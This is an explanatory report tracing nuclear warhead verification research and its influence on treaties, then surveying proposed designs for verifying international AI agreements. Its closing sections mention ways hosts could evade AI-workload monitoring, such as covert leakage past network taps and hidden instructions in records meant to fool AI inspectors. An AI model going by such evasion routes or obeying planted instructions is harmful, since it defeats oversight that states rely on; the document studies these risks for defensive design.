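The night before, Cochran had learned that he would have only ten minutes to record. (His colleague Steve Fetter remembers the limit as five minutes in Columbia University's *Steve Fetter Oral History*.) A KGB officer stood over them to enforce the limit. Cochran explains in *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011) that he and Fetter inserted setup and calibration periods before the official count and recorded those too. They came away with 24 minutes of data. The extra data was good for the physics, but a security officer at a weapons plant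 could cite how they got it as a reason never to let inspectors bring their own equipment.

### What the gamma rays and neutrons showed

The warhead's spectrum contained gamma rays from uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports that the detector registered about 393 gamma rays a second above the warhead, 36 on the empty launch tube next to it, and 11 on the deck about 30 metres away.

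These counts also show why a warhead is so hard to detect from a distance. The physicists estimated the natural background above the launch tube at 22 counts a second, so the warhead added about 371. Its contribution falls with the square of the distance, so at 20 metres it would have been 371 × (0.73 ÷ 20)², or about half a count per second. A long measurement could detect that if the background were steady. But on the *Slava* the background varied by about a factor of two from place to place, which reduced the practical range of a simple count to between two and five metres. Looking for radiation at the particular energies emitted by uranium-235 or plutonium-239 gave a range of about four metres above the warhead and more convincing evidence that the object was a warhead.

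Neutrons were detectable from farther away. Two Soviet helicopters carrying large neutron detectors flew slowly past the ship, one at about 30 metres and the other at nearly 80. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, divided the ship into ten zones along its length and set an alarm threshold for each. At the shorter distance, the zone with the missile gave 6.9 counts a second above background, against a threshold of 2.5. At the longer distance, it gave 2.9, just above the threshold of 2.7. The closer helicopter also recorded a borderline signal from a zone without a warhead.

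The helicopter system was originally a spying tool. Belyaev and colleagues disclosed that the Soviet navy had tried it on NATO ships in 1978 and 1979 and had detected nuclear weapons on several American ones, including the aircraft carrier *America*. At the time, the US Navy refused to confirm or deny whether its ships carried nuclear weapons, although the Soviet navy could sometimes detect them from the air.

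Two other Soviet detectors failed. One, on a truck on the deck of a vessel alongside, registered radiation from the *Slava*'s steel but could not pick out the warhead. The other was on shore, too far away to detect it.

Everyone knew where the warhead was, and nobody tried to hide it. The scientists agreed that shielding or a nearby reactor could defeat their detectors. A navy could also keep the warheads on shore and load them in a crisis. In a November 1989 article, Cochran proposed combining dockside detectors, tags and seals on missile containers, and short-notice inspections. He wrote that he believed the two countries could verify a ban on nuclear cruise missiles aboard surface ships. In 2026 he said of removing warheads from surface ships, "I knew you couldn't verify it", and described the project as a chance to do some experiments. He may have been remembering only what the detectors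 could do by themselves, but the 1989 article did not suggest that he had such doubts.

### What the spectrum gave away

Fetter and colleagues tested whether the reading exposed the weapon's design by building simplified models of the warhead and adjusting the layers until the calculated gamma rays matched the measured ones. Many different models fitted, because a change in one layer could offset a change in another. They concluded that measurements lasting less than an hour, taken from a few positions, could not reveal sensitive details. They published the spectrum in *Science* in May 1990.

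Russian weapons laboratories disputed that conclusion. Scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, started with a library of American designs and looked for the parameters that best matched the published spectrum. Cochran heard that they had identified the general type of weapon. He thought the Chinese might have done the same, but did not believe the result harmed Soviet security.

His account of the Livermore work is second-hand but plausible. A university physicist has to consider almost any arrangement of uranium, plutonium and explosive, while someone who has seen dozens of real designs can immediately discard most of them. Such a person can therefore learn more from the same 24 minutes of data, which may be harmless in the physicist's hands, and nobody could control who read the spectrum once it was in print.

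The spectrum also showed that the Soviet Union must have made at least some of its weapons uranium from reprocessed reactor fuel. It contained gamma rays from a decay product of uranium-232, an isotope that forms in reactors.

Fetter and colleagues took their measurements first and worked out afterwards what they had learned, which no weapons laboratory would normally accept. They later suggested using a detector that recorded only a few narrow bands of energy. The system that Los Alamos showed to Russian visitors in 2000 used a similar precaution.

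### VERTIC and the Nuclear Threat Initiative

Cochran says that once American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories, NRDC was no longer needed and moved on to other issues. VERTIC, a London charity founded in 1986, still works on verification. It publishes its research openly, runs workshops, and helps governments ratify agreements and write them into national law, according to its *Building Trust Through Verification*. The legal work gets less attention than detectors, but without a national law, a treaty may not give inspectors the right to enter a private factory.

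VERTIC contributed to warhead research mainly by observing the exercises between Norway and the United Kingdom. In its report, VERTIC was less confident than the inspectors and more critical of the hosts. The two governments would have found it harder to criticise their own project in this way.

But an observer needs an invitation, and VERTIC also relies on governments for some of its money. Norway's foreign ministry, which had helped to fund the exercises, later paid for a VERTIC project on training people in several countries, described in VERTIC's *Regional Hubs for Research and Capacity-Building on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*. The project ran from 2018 to 2021, years after VERTIC published its criticism, so there is little reason to suspect that the money softened the criticism. NGO Explorer's *The Verification Research Training and Information Centre (Vertic)* lists the charity's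 latest annual income as £1.7 million. That is roughly half of the $5 million a year that a single NNSA university consortium can receive, and it also has to cover VERTIC's other work.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has concentrated on bringing officials and experts together. Media owner Ted Turner and former US senator Sam Nunn founded it as a private organisation. Its Verification Pilot Project, the two-year study that fed into the International Partnership, involved more than 40 experts from a dozen countries, according to NTI's *Verification Pilot Project*. NTI ran the project with senior officials from the US Defense, Energy and State Departments and the governments of Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The four countries later formed the Quad.

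The project produced four reports in July 2014 under the title *Innovating Verification*. One summarised the series, and NTI's *Innovating Verification Overview* describes the other three:

- A report on baseline declarations asked how a state could declare all its warheads and nuclear material, and how others could check the declaration without learning secrets. Such a declaration gives inspectors a starting total, without which they cannot tell whether any warheads are missing.
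- A report on "societal verification" examined what outsiders could learn from commercial satellite images, social media and large sets of public data.
- A report on global capacity recommended training specialists in many more countries.

Corey Hinderstein of NTI argued that the United States and Russia should not develop the next set of tools alone, because other countries also had expertise and creativity to offer. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 40* reported her remarks.

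### Checking that a site is empty

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is part of the UN, but it works much like these organisations. It takes money from interested governments, finds partners and publishes the results. On 8 March 2023 it held a mock inspection at a former air defence site near Menzingen, Switzerland. Its partners were the Swiss Armed Forces, Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, Princeton University and Open Nuclear Network. The Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland supported the work, according to *Summary of the Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023).

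The inspectors had to confirm that the site held no nuclear weapons. This is much easier than warhead authentication, because if the host is telling the truth, there is no weapon on the site and no design to protect. UNIDIR's *Nuclear Disarmament Verification in Practice* argues that verifying removal needs no sensitive information, so states could agree on it more easily, even during a crisis.

Preparations for the Menzingen verification experiment took more than a year and drew on inspections under START, New START, the INF Treaty and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, according to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Partners with UNIDIR on Menzingen Verification Experiment*. UNIDIR wrote a model protocol for the visit, and the organisers bought commercial satellite images to help monitor the site. During the inspection a host team accompanied the inspectors, who used neutron and gamma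 detectors to check selected objects in storage.

The method would suit an agreement to remove nuclear weapons from a region or from certain bases. Inspectors would still have to rule out shielding, and the *Slava* results show that gamma detectors have to be close to a warhead to detect it. Inspectors also can't tell from an empty bunker where the warheads went or how many exist elsewhere. Menzingen was an easy place to test the method because Switzerland has no nuclear weapons and its army had no reason to obstruct the search. Researchers would learn more by repeating the exercise at a base that once stored real warheads and still has other military secrets.

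### Monitoring from a distance

In November 2025, three months before New START expired, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda 2025), a proposal for monitoring nuclear arsenals without on-site inspections. Igor Morić of Princeton and Matt Korda of FAS present the approach as a way forward for arms control verification. They call it "cooperative technical means", a play on "national technical means", which each side uses without the other's help. Defense Daily's *Remote Sensing Could Help Fill Void In On-Site Nuclear Inspections, FAS Says* reported that both government and commercial images could help fill the gap in on-site inspections.

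Remote monitoring can work even when neither side receives the other's inspectors, the problem that ended New START inspections in practice. It also lets small states and private analysts play a larger part, since they can buy many of the same images.

The Federation of American Scientists is worried, in *Inspections Without Inspectors*, that the United States and Russia could now add hundreds of warheads to missiles they already have. Satellite images cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, which inspectors used to check in person. Remote monitoring would therefore be most useful for an agreement that limited missiles and launchers, as the earliest treaties did. For warheads, it could add evidence about movements around bases and storage sites, but counting them would require another method.

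### Access, money and consent

The five organisations differ most in how close they came to weapons and whose permission they needed.

| Organisation | Closest access | Money and ties | Consent it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRDC | The area around a test site, and a real warhead | Foundations and individual donors | Soviet leaders, and American visas and export licences |
| VERTIC | Exercises with a mock bomb | Some government grants | An invitation from the host governments |
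| NTI | Officials and experts from a dozen countries | Private organisation, working with four governments | Officials' willingness to take part |
| UNIDIR | A former air defence site | Three European governments | The Swiss Armed Forces |
| FAS | Satellite images | Independent think tank | None for the study, but both governments to carry it out |

NRDC had the best access because Gorbachev wanted to demonstrate openness and could overrule his own weapons scientists. Velikhov said the project was nongovernmental because Washington had not proposed a joint effort, according to the 1986 news report *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. Cochran said in 2026 that such cooperation would be impossible with today's leaders. In *Scientists can save nuclear arms control* (2026), Stanford's security centre, CISAC, considers whether scientists can step in again now that New START has ended.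 They could propose experiments, but it is hard to think of a nuclear-armed government that would now offer a warhead for one.

Foundation money let NRDC start within weeks and proceed even though the administration disliked the project. The Plowshares Fund, the Rockefeller Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and the Union of Concerned Scientists supported the warhead measurements. The sums were small compared with the budget of a government programme, and they paid for demonstrations, which are much cheaper than running a monitoring network for decades.

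Private organisations can also host conversations that officials cannot easily start. In October 1991 NRDC and FAS held a workshop in Washington with Soviet specialists. Thomas Neff of MIT suggested there to a senior Soviet nuclear official that the United States buy uranium from dismantled weapons. The two governments later agreed to such a deal, and between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel.

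### Objections to private diplomacy

Critics could fairly say that NRDC was not a neutral investigator. It wanted a test ban, and its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) states that the project's purpose was "to demonstrate that verification is not an obstacle" to one. NRDC had therefore adopted its conclusion before collecting the data. Some of its own scientists were uncomfortable, and one member of the California team said in the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts* that he wanted to distance himself from any political leanings NRDC might have. He strongly suspected that Soviet motives were not just scientific, but thought the experiments could still be valuable.

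His suspicion was correct. Cochran himself says that Velikhov used the visits to promote Gorbachev's policy of openness. The Soviet government decided what the Americans saw and when they had to switch off their instruments. A government can use such visits to gain a reputation for openness without accepting any lasting obligation. But the visitors sometimes saw things that embarrassed their hosts. During one trip they toured a large Siberian radar whose location violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and the Soviet Union later began to dismantle it.

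Private diplomacy can also weaken a government's negotiating position. The Reagan administration wanted Moscow to accept CORRTEX, and a well-publicised American project promoting seismology made this harder. Elected officials, not NRDC's donors, are responsible for such choices. But the administration's opponents in Congress were elected too, and they used the project's results to challenge the administration's claim that nobody could verify a test ban.

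Another objection is that private groups cannot offer reciprocity. NRDC brought Americans to a Soviet warhead but could not give Soviet scientists the same access in the United States. In December 1991 it tried to use the Soviet weapons left in Ukraine as an opportunity to arrange joint verification of warhead dismantlement. A Soviet general said his side would take part only if the US government was directly involved. American officials did not want Russians near American warheads, so the proposal went no further.

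## Did research done before a treaty shape what was agreed?

No treaty has used NRDC's 1991 proposal or most of the other research on warheads. The table lists the main nuclear programmes, with the delay measured from the start of each programme to the signing of the agreement that used its results.

| Programme | Started | Sponsor | Known cost | Main product | Agreement that used it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
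| Project Vela | 1959 | US Defense Department | About $18 million a year for seismology | Seismographs and ways to identify explosions | Indirectly, the test-ban treaties of 1974 and 1996 | 15 and 37 years |
| Field Test 34 | 1967 | US Defense Department and arms control agency | | Figures on access, detection and lost secrets | No treaty | |
| Group of Scientific Experts | 1976 | Governments at the Geneva disarmament conference | | Design for a world seismic network | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 20 years |
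| Sandia portal monitoring | 1983 | US Defense Department | | Equipment for watching a factory gate | INF Treaty, 1987 | 4 years |
| NRDC seismic stations | 1986 | Foundations and donors | About $1 million at first | Stations near both countries' test sites | No treaty directly | |
| Joint Verification Experiment | 1988 | US and Soviet governments | | Trial of two ways to measure a test's yield | Threshold Test Ban Treaty protocol, 1990 | 2 years |
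| Black Sea experiment | 1989 | Foundations, NRDC and the Soviet side | | Radiation readings from a real warhead | No treaty | |
| Trilateral Initiative | 1996 | United States, Russia and the IAEA | | Attribute measurement system and model agreement | No treaty | |
| UK–Norway Initiative | 2007 | British and Norwegian governments | | Information barrier and inspection exercises | No treaty | |
| Michigan's first consortium | 2014 | NNSA | $25 million over five years | Trained staff and new measurement methods | No treaty | |
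| IPNDV | 2014 | US State Department, NTI and member states | | 14-step model and exercises | No treaty | |
| Quad | 2015 | Four governments | | Inspection exercise at a former weapons base | No treaty | |

Treaties have used the work of four of the twelve programmes. Of the other eight, all but the NRDC stations dealt mainly with warheads, which no treaty has yet required inspectors to authenticate. The two shortest delays between research and its use in a treaty are a little misleading, because Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, began its work when the Pentagon wanted a particular missile agreement, and the Joint Verification Experiment served a treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union had already signed.

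### What the test-ban research achieved

Supporters of early research can point to the test-ban negotiations of 1994 to 1996, when diplomats could adopt the network design of the Group of Scientific Experts. Without it, they would have had to work out station types and data formats while negotiating everything else, much as the delegates of 1958 did. The Joint Verification Experiment had an even quicker effect, since the two presidents signed a protocol based on it less than two years later.

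Better seismology did much less to bring forward the comprehensive ban itself. According to Richards and Zavales, monitoring was good enough for Washington almost thirty years before governments signed the ban. Research gave the negotiators a better system to adopt, but it seems to have had little influence on when they wanted one.

### A factory gate in Votkinsk

The INF Treaty's inspection system was set up far more quickly. The United States presented a draft treaty with detailed verification measures on 4 March 1987. By July the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to exchange data and to let inspectors check its missile stocks and watch missiles being destroyed, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The leaders signed the treaty on 8 December, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. On 1 July, 29 American inspectors landed in Moscow, according to the Federation's *Initial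 Inspections at Votkinsk*. Nineteen of them were going on to a missile factory at Votkinsk.

Under the INF Treaty, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors living beside one plant in the other country, an arrangement called continuous portal monitoring. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes the American team at Votkinsk and the Soviet team at a former rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. The inspectors at Magna watched traffic leaving the plant, patrolled the fence, and examined any vehicle carrying a missile stage or cargo above an agreed size.

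Much of this was improvised. The American commander at Votkinsk recalled that his compound, where the Americans would stay for 13 years, had been an empty field in May 1988. For the first six weeks, until contractors arrived, teams that had trained for other inspections took 15-day turns there. The Soviet Defence Ministry hurriedly hired a group of young language graduates to work at the site, according to The Moscow Times (2012).

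The difficult technical problem was telling two missiles apart. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which it allowed. Their first stages looked the same, but their second stages had different dimensions. Opening every canister would have revealed far more about the SS-25 than the Soviet Union was willing to show. The American solution was CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railway car. It measured the length and diameter of the second stage as a cable pulled the car through a building.

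CargoScan was not ready when the inspectors arrived. In June 1989 Soviet engineers were still working on its buildings, and Soviet officials had not approved its technical documents. The two governments signed detailed rules for it that December, and the X-ray source was installed a month later, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In March 1990 they disagreed about whether it was ready to use, and a missile left the plant during the dispute, as Lifflander (2015) recounts. CargoScan began operating at the end of that month, 22 months after the treaty took effect, once the Americans had changed some of its technical and operating details.

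Work on neutron detectors also continued after a treaty was signed. Sandia built new ones for New START to confirm that objects were not nuclear. American inspectors first used them in Russia around the beginning of 2018, more than seven years after the signing.

### How much preparation there had been

Work on the INF Treaty's verification system began years before the treaty was signed in 1987. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) use the treaty to test their theory of arms control. They report in the appendix that the Pentagon asked Sandia for ideas on monitoring factory gates in late 1983, just after the first round of talks had collapsed. By 1986 the laboratory was working on specific designs, and around that time it built a full-scale demonstration site. Academics were also studying verification technology, and *Arms control verification*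 (Tsipis, Hafemeister and Janeway, 1986) contains papers from a conference on the subject held at MIT in February 1984.

A government that expected to negotiate paid for about four years of preparation on one fairly narrow problem. A Livermore case study, *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, treats the INF equipment as an example of technology that can help diplomacy as well as monitor a treaty. American experts had to explain the X-ray method to Soviet negotiators, and Coe and Vaynman think this helped persuade the Soviets that the risk to their secrets was low.

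But Soviet leaders had begun to change their minds about inspections before that. In late summer 1986 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was telling the military that American inspection requests were harmless enough. At a Politburo meeting on conventional forces that August, the chief of the general staff objected that visitors would discover how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him. Soviet negotiators later offered to let Americans inside missile factories, which was more than the United States was asking for.

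The Americans had meanwhile become less enthusiastic about inspections. In the early 1980s they had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but as a treaty became likely, officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States. Some called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because the inspectors could have demanded to see a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspections at all. The decision to accept some inspections was political on both sides, and Sandia's work made it easier to agree on what the inspectors would do at the gate.

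### Verification as a political bargain

The INF story fits the view of the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who wrote *The Politics of Verification* (1999). Coe and Vaynman place her among scholars who think domestic politics is the main obstacle to arms control. On this view, no calculation can establish how much verification is enough, because people who disagree about a treaty's value will also disagree about how much cheating matters. A verification system is therefore a bargain between those groups as well as between the two governments. Allan Krass had made the related point, in a 1985 book for SIPRI, that most people would never be able to judge monitoring technology for themselves because it is so complex and so much of it is secret.

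If this is right, research will rarely win over a treaty's opponents, because they can respond to each improvement by asking for more. It can still help supporters finish an agreement when they already have enough votes. The 1963 argument over eight inspections or three looks like a bargain of this kind. Gleason (2024) finds a similar pattern in space arms control, where failures that were often blamed on verification had more to do with politics and strategy.

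### Why inspection can be dangerous to accept

Coe and Vaynman instead argue that arms control is rare because monitoring strong enough to reassure one side can expose the other to attack. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles can also learn details that would help their own side bomb it.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. A deal has to make cheating unattractive. If we ignore the small discount that they apply to future gains, the condition is:

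*S* × [*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] ≥ *pG* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, *d* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not succeeded, and *c* is the cost of the attempt. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and *S* is the benefit of the deal, which the cheater loses if the other side detects the attempt.

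Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 60, *c* is 1 and *p* is 10%. The expected gain from cheating is 6 − 1 = 5. The expected loss is 20 × (0.1 + 0.9*d*), or 2 + 18*d*, so a detection rate of about 17% is enough to deter it. If the state can arm faster and *p* rises to 20%, the expected gain is 11 and the expected loss is 4 + 16*d*, so deterrence requires a detection rate of about 44%.

There is also an upper limit on how much monitoring a deal can include. The inspecting state may learn something useful for a war from each increase in monitoring, and beyond some point it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If that point came at a detection rate of 30%, the two sides could make a deal in the first example but not in the second.

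This theory gives research a more important role than Gallagher's does. A better instrument can detect more cheating without revealing more, which makes a deal easier to reach. CargoScan did this by measuring only what was needed to tell the two missiles apart. Information barriers and zero-knowledge methods are attempts to do the same for warheads.

Better monitoring from a distance can help too, and satellites are the best example. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspections that the Soviet Union refused and that American officials privately disliked. By the time the two countries negotiated SALT I, signed in 1972, satellites could reliably count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers. The technology directly shaped what was agreed, although it was developed for spying rather than through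 research for a treaty.

Better instruments can't remove some of the risks of inspection. An information barrier can hide an object's design from inspectors, but not the building they enter or the fact that a warehouse is empty. In the 1990s, inspectors looking for weapons in Iraq wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, where they could also have learned how to find and kill him, and the CIA had reportedly infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were.

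### Which explanation fits better

Coe and Vaynman have a direct reply to Gallagher. If inspections carried no military risk, they say, both governments could accept whatever level of inspection the most suspicious politicians demanded, and the domestic argument would end. This is persuasive about politicians whose real worry is cheating, but less so about those who oppose the treaty itself and use verification as a respectable reason.

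Some of Coe and Vaynman's evidence supports Gallagher. They report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad. They also quote Shevardnadze's memoir, which says that opposition to inspections was basically an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman take this to mean that Soviet leaders discovered inspections were less dangerous than they had thought, but it could equally mean that politicians overruled a military that wanted to avoid embarrassment.

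Vaynman has since given more weight to domestic politics. In her new book, she argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make agreements between enemies possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

The theory based on the danger of exposure seems to explain fairly well which inspections governments will accept, while the one based on domestic politics seems better at explaining when they want an agreement at all. The Trilateral Initiative fits either theory. Mayhew and colleagues attribute its end to lost political momentum and to open questions about whether inspectors could trust the equipment and what would count as irreversible.

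### The Uppsala counts

A larger set of treaties might help separate these explanations. Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre keeps a database of arms control agreements, and in April 2026 about 60 professionals and students spent two days analysing it. Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40% of 128 agreements, dating from 1817 to 2021, did not provide for oversight.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines who carried out inspections under 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. An international body carried out the inspections in 4.9% of bilateral cases and 47.4% of multilateral ones. These last two percentages fit 3 out of 61 mechanisms and 18 out of 38, so the tenfold difference probably depends on three bilateral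 cases. Some treaties also contributed several mechanisms, so the sample is effectively smaller than 99.

The third analysis, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, whether inspections happen automatically, provisions on satellites and other national intelligence, and how much of a weapon's life the checks cover. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access carry the most weight. START I scored 58.7, New START 56.8 and the INF Treaty 53.7, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8.

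Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions, which the team attributes to the politics of each negotiation. The three highest-scoring treaties were all between Washington and Moscow, which had similar reasons to check on each other and similar means of doing so.

The ranking depends on weights the team chose. A high score means that a treaty provided for a lot of verification, whether or not that verification worked well. The database contains only agreements that governments reached, so it can't show why other negotiations failed. The published analyses also don't measure how much research came before each treaty, so they can't test whether early research leads to stronger verification.

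### When governments took up research

That leaves a handful of cases to judge from. In every case where a treaty used the research, governments had come to want an agreement that needed it. The Group of Scientific Experts waited 18 years for negotiations on a comprehensive ban to begin, and Sandia waited about four years for a missile treaty. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that in current diplomacy, the two sides have to be open to a deal before it is worth asking how to enforce one.

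Testing by both rivals also helped. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each government tried the other's preferred method before accepting both. By contrast, the Soviet side had to approve CargoScan, an American machine, after signing the treaty, and the two governments spent nearly two years settling the details. Familiar equipment might have shortened that delay, though the treaty came into force without it.

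There is less evidence about people who move between research and negotiation. The Group of Scientific Experts was still working while diplomats negotiated the ban. In the INF talks, American technical experts explained their methods directly to the Soviet side. In 1963, by contrast, the seismologist Frank Press never got to meet his Soviet counterparts. Access to experts is also of limited use if agencies don't know what the others are developing. GAO's *Arms Control* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that American verification research needed stronger coordination between agencies.

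Experience can also come from an earlier treaty. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, and the superpowers accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Inspectors learned on the job at Votkinsk, and START I later extended inspections to long-range weapons, which mattered more.

Political demand seems to matter more than the other conditions. The Trilateral Initiative met most of them but led to no agreement. American inspectors went to Votkinsk long before the Soviet side approved their X-ray machine.

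## AI verification research programmes and their funders

AI verification researchers are mostly working ahead of demand from governments, as warhead verification researchers did. By late 2026 they had published several designs, run a few laboratory experiments and started two pilot systems. Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, a British engineering company building one of the pilots, estimated in August 2026 that about 15 engineers worldwide worked on AI verification full-time. He gave the estimate in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, where he was arguing for more funding, so he had a reason to stress how small the field was.

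### From verifiable claims to treaty designs

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* traces the field to a 2020 paper published a month before OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model. In it, researchers from OpenAI, Google, several universities and think tanks called for experts in computer security, hardware and cryptography to help make claims about AI development checkable.

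An inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is calculating. Some recent AI chips, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell models, partly address this with confidential computing, in which the chip keeps its data encrypted and issues a signed statement of which software it is running. This already works on a limited scale for calculations that are not very sensitive. But everyone has to trust the manufacturer and its handling of the encryption keys, and the protection is weak against physical tampering. A government guarding its most advanced AI from a rival would need much stronger protection.

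By 2025 researchers were studying how to verify whole agreements. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report with 27 authors, examined a range of possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how hard they would be to check. It compared two ways of making confidential computing verifiable and discussed the political trade-offs. It also argued that investing in verification now could affect which agreements are politically possible later. Satellites, for example, helped make the missile limits of 1972 politically possible.

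Much of the technical work of verification is the same whatever an agreement limits. One treaty might cap the number of operations used to train a model, while another might require every model to score below a set level on a test of dangerous abilities. In both cases, inspectors need to establish which model, data and code the host used, then run the agreed check on them. Inspectors cannot determine whether the rule would reduce the danger.

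### A design without shared chips

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes one possible system in detail. Its author, Naci Cankaya, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. He published the paper as a draft in June and asked readers to point out its mistakes.

He imagines that the United States, China and others have agreed to run only approved models and to forbid certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns. Knowing how much computing a country did would not reveal a violation of those rules, so he wants evidence about each workload. He also wants a system that engineers could add to existing data centres within weeks or months. It should cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the monitored hardware.

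The design avoids any digital chip that both sides would have to trust, partly because nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build shared electronics and succeeded only with very simple devices. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in a way that is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Each side would therefore trust only its own computers, and the parts that both sides need to inspect would be simple optical ones, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibres.

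Checking one user's request to a model would go roughly like this:

1. Copy the traffic. A network tap copies everything that passes along the cable between a group of AI chips and the outside world, including the request and the model's answer.
2. Make fingerprints. The tap converts each batch of data into a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the data. Only the hashes go to the inspector.
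3. Check the tap. The host sees everything that the tap sends out and recalculates the hashes, to make sure that the inspector's device is not smuggling out secrets.
4. Keep the records. The host stores the original data and writes a list of what each part is.
5. Challenge. At any later time, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The host has to feed the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre.
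6. Recompute. The group has at least three computers. The host trusts one, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each runs the request through the declared model again and compares the answer with the recorded one.
7. Report. The computers also check whether the model and its use were allowed. If all three agree, the inspector learns that the sample passed, or which hashes look suspicious.

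A host that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the check. A recomputed answer that differs from the record is harder to interpret, because the host may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, but a cheater could always blame the equipment if they excused them all. Cankaya says the parties need an agreed procedure for investigating such cases but does not propose one.

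### Getting the same answer twice

Recomputation is hard because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and these differences can eventually change a word in the model's answer. Cankaya proposes that the host record the type of chip, the software, the exact model, how it divided the work between chips, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment.

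He has tested this with a program that reproduced the exact arithmetic of Qwen3 4B, a small, openly available model. He did not design the program for speed, and companies' leading models are much larger. The acceptable slowdown in recomputation would depend mainly on how many samples the inspector wanted to check.

The equipment for copying traffic is closer to being ready. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya notes that the German stock exchange already uses taps built on programmable chips. He estimates that taps on the cables leaving a data centre would add less than 0.01% to its cost, while taps on the much busier links inside would add about 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million for the outside cables and $20 million to $150 million for the internal links. The lower estimate assumes that total traffic is no more than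 about a hundred times the traffic from users' requests, which he lists as still to be measured.

The cheaper option works only if the host cannot get data past the taps, for instance by radio or along the power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers could realistically keep such leaks below a few thousand bits a second but could not eliminate them. A leak of 1,000 bits a second carries about 125 characters of plain text, which is enough for a host to converse secretly with a model, although smuggling out a terabyte of model data would take more than two centuries.

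### How many checks are enough

Random sampling keeps the inspector's workload down, because the number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre. If a share *p* of the host's records is false and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one record in a hundred is false, a single check has a 99% chance of missing the problem, but 300 checks have only about a 5% chance.

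| Records checked | Chance of catching 1% false | Chance of catching 0.1% false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Cankaya applies this to a hypothetical fleet of 200,000 AI chips answering 17 billion requests a day. He assumes the checks use zero-knowledge proofs, the cryptographic method that inspired Princeton's warhead test. These would remove the need for the sealed computers, but they are slow. Researchers have proved one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in 803 seconds on one chip, so a chip could produce about 108 proofs a day. If a hundred chips produced only proofs and every proof succeeded, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests had broken the rules.

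Of 17 billion requests, 0.028% is nearly five million. A host that broke the rules 170,000 times a day would have about a 10% chance of being caught on any given day and a 96% chance over a month, by which time it would have made more than five million forbidden requests. Sampling is therefore well suited to catching a long, large-scale violation, such as a secret research programme that uses a model constantly, but much less likely to catch a single dangerous request.

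The calculation also assumes that a check always recognises a violation. This is reasonable when checking whether the host ran an unapproved model, but recognising a forbidden purpose requires judgement. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors to make that judgement, and lists their resistance to deception as an open problem, since the records could contain hidden instructions meant to fool them.

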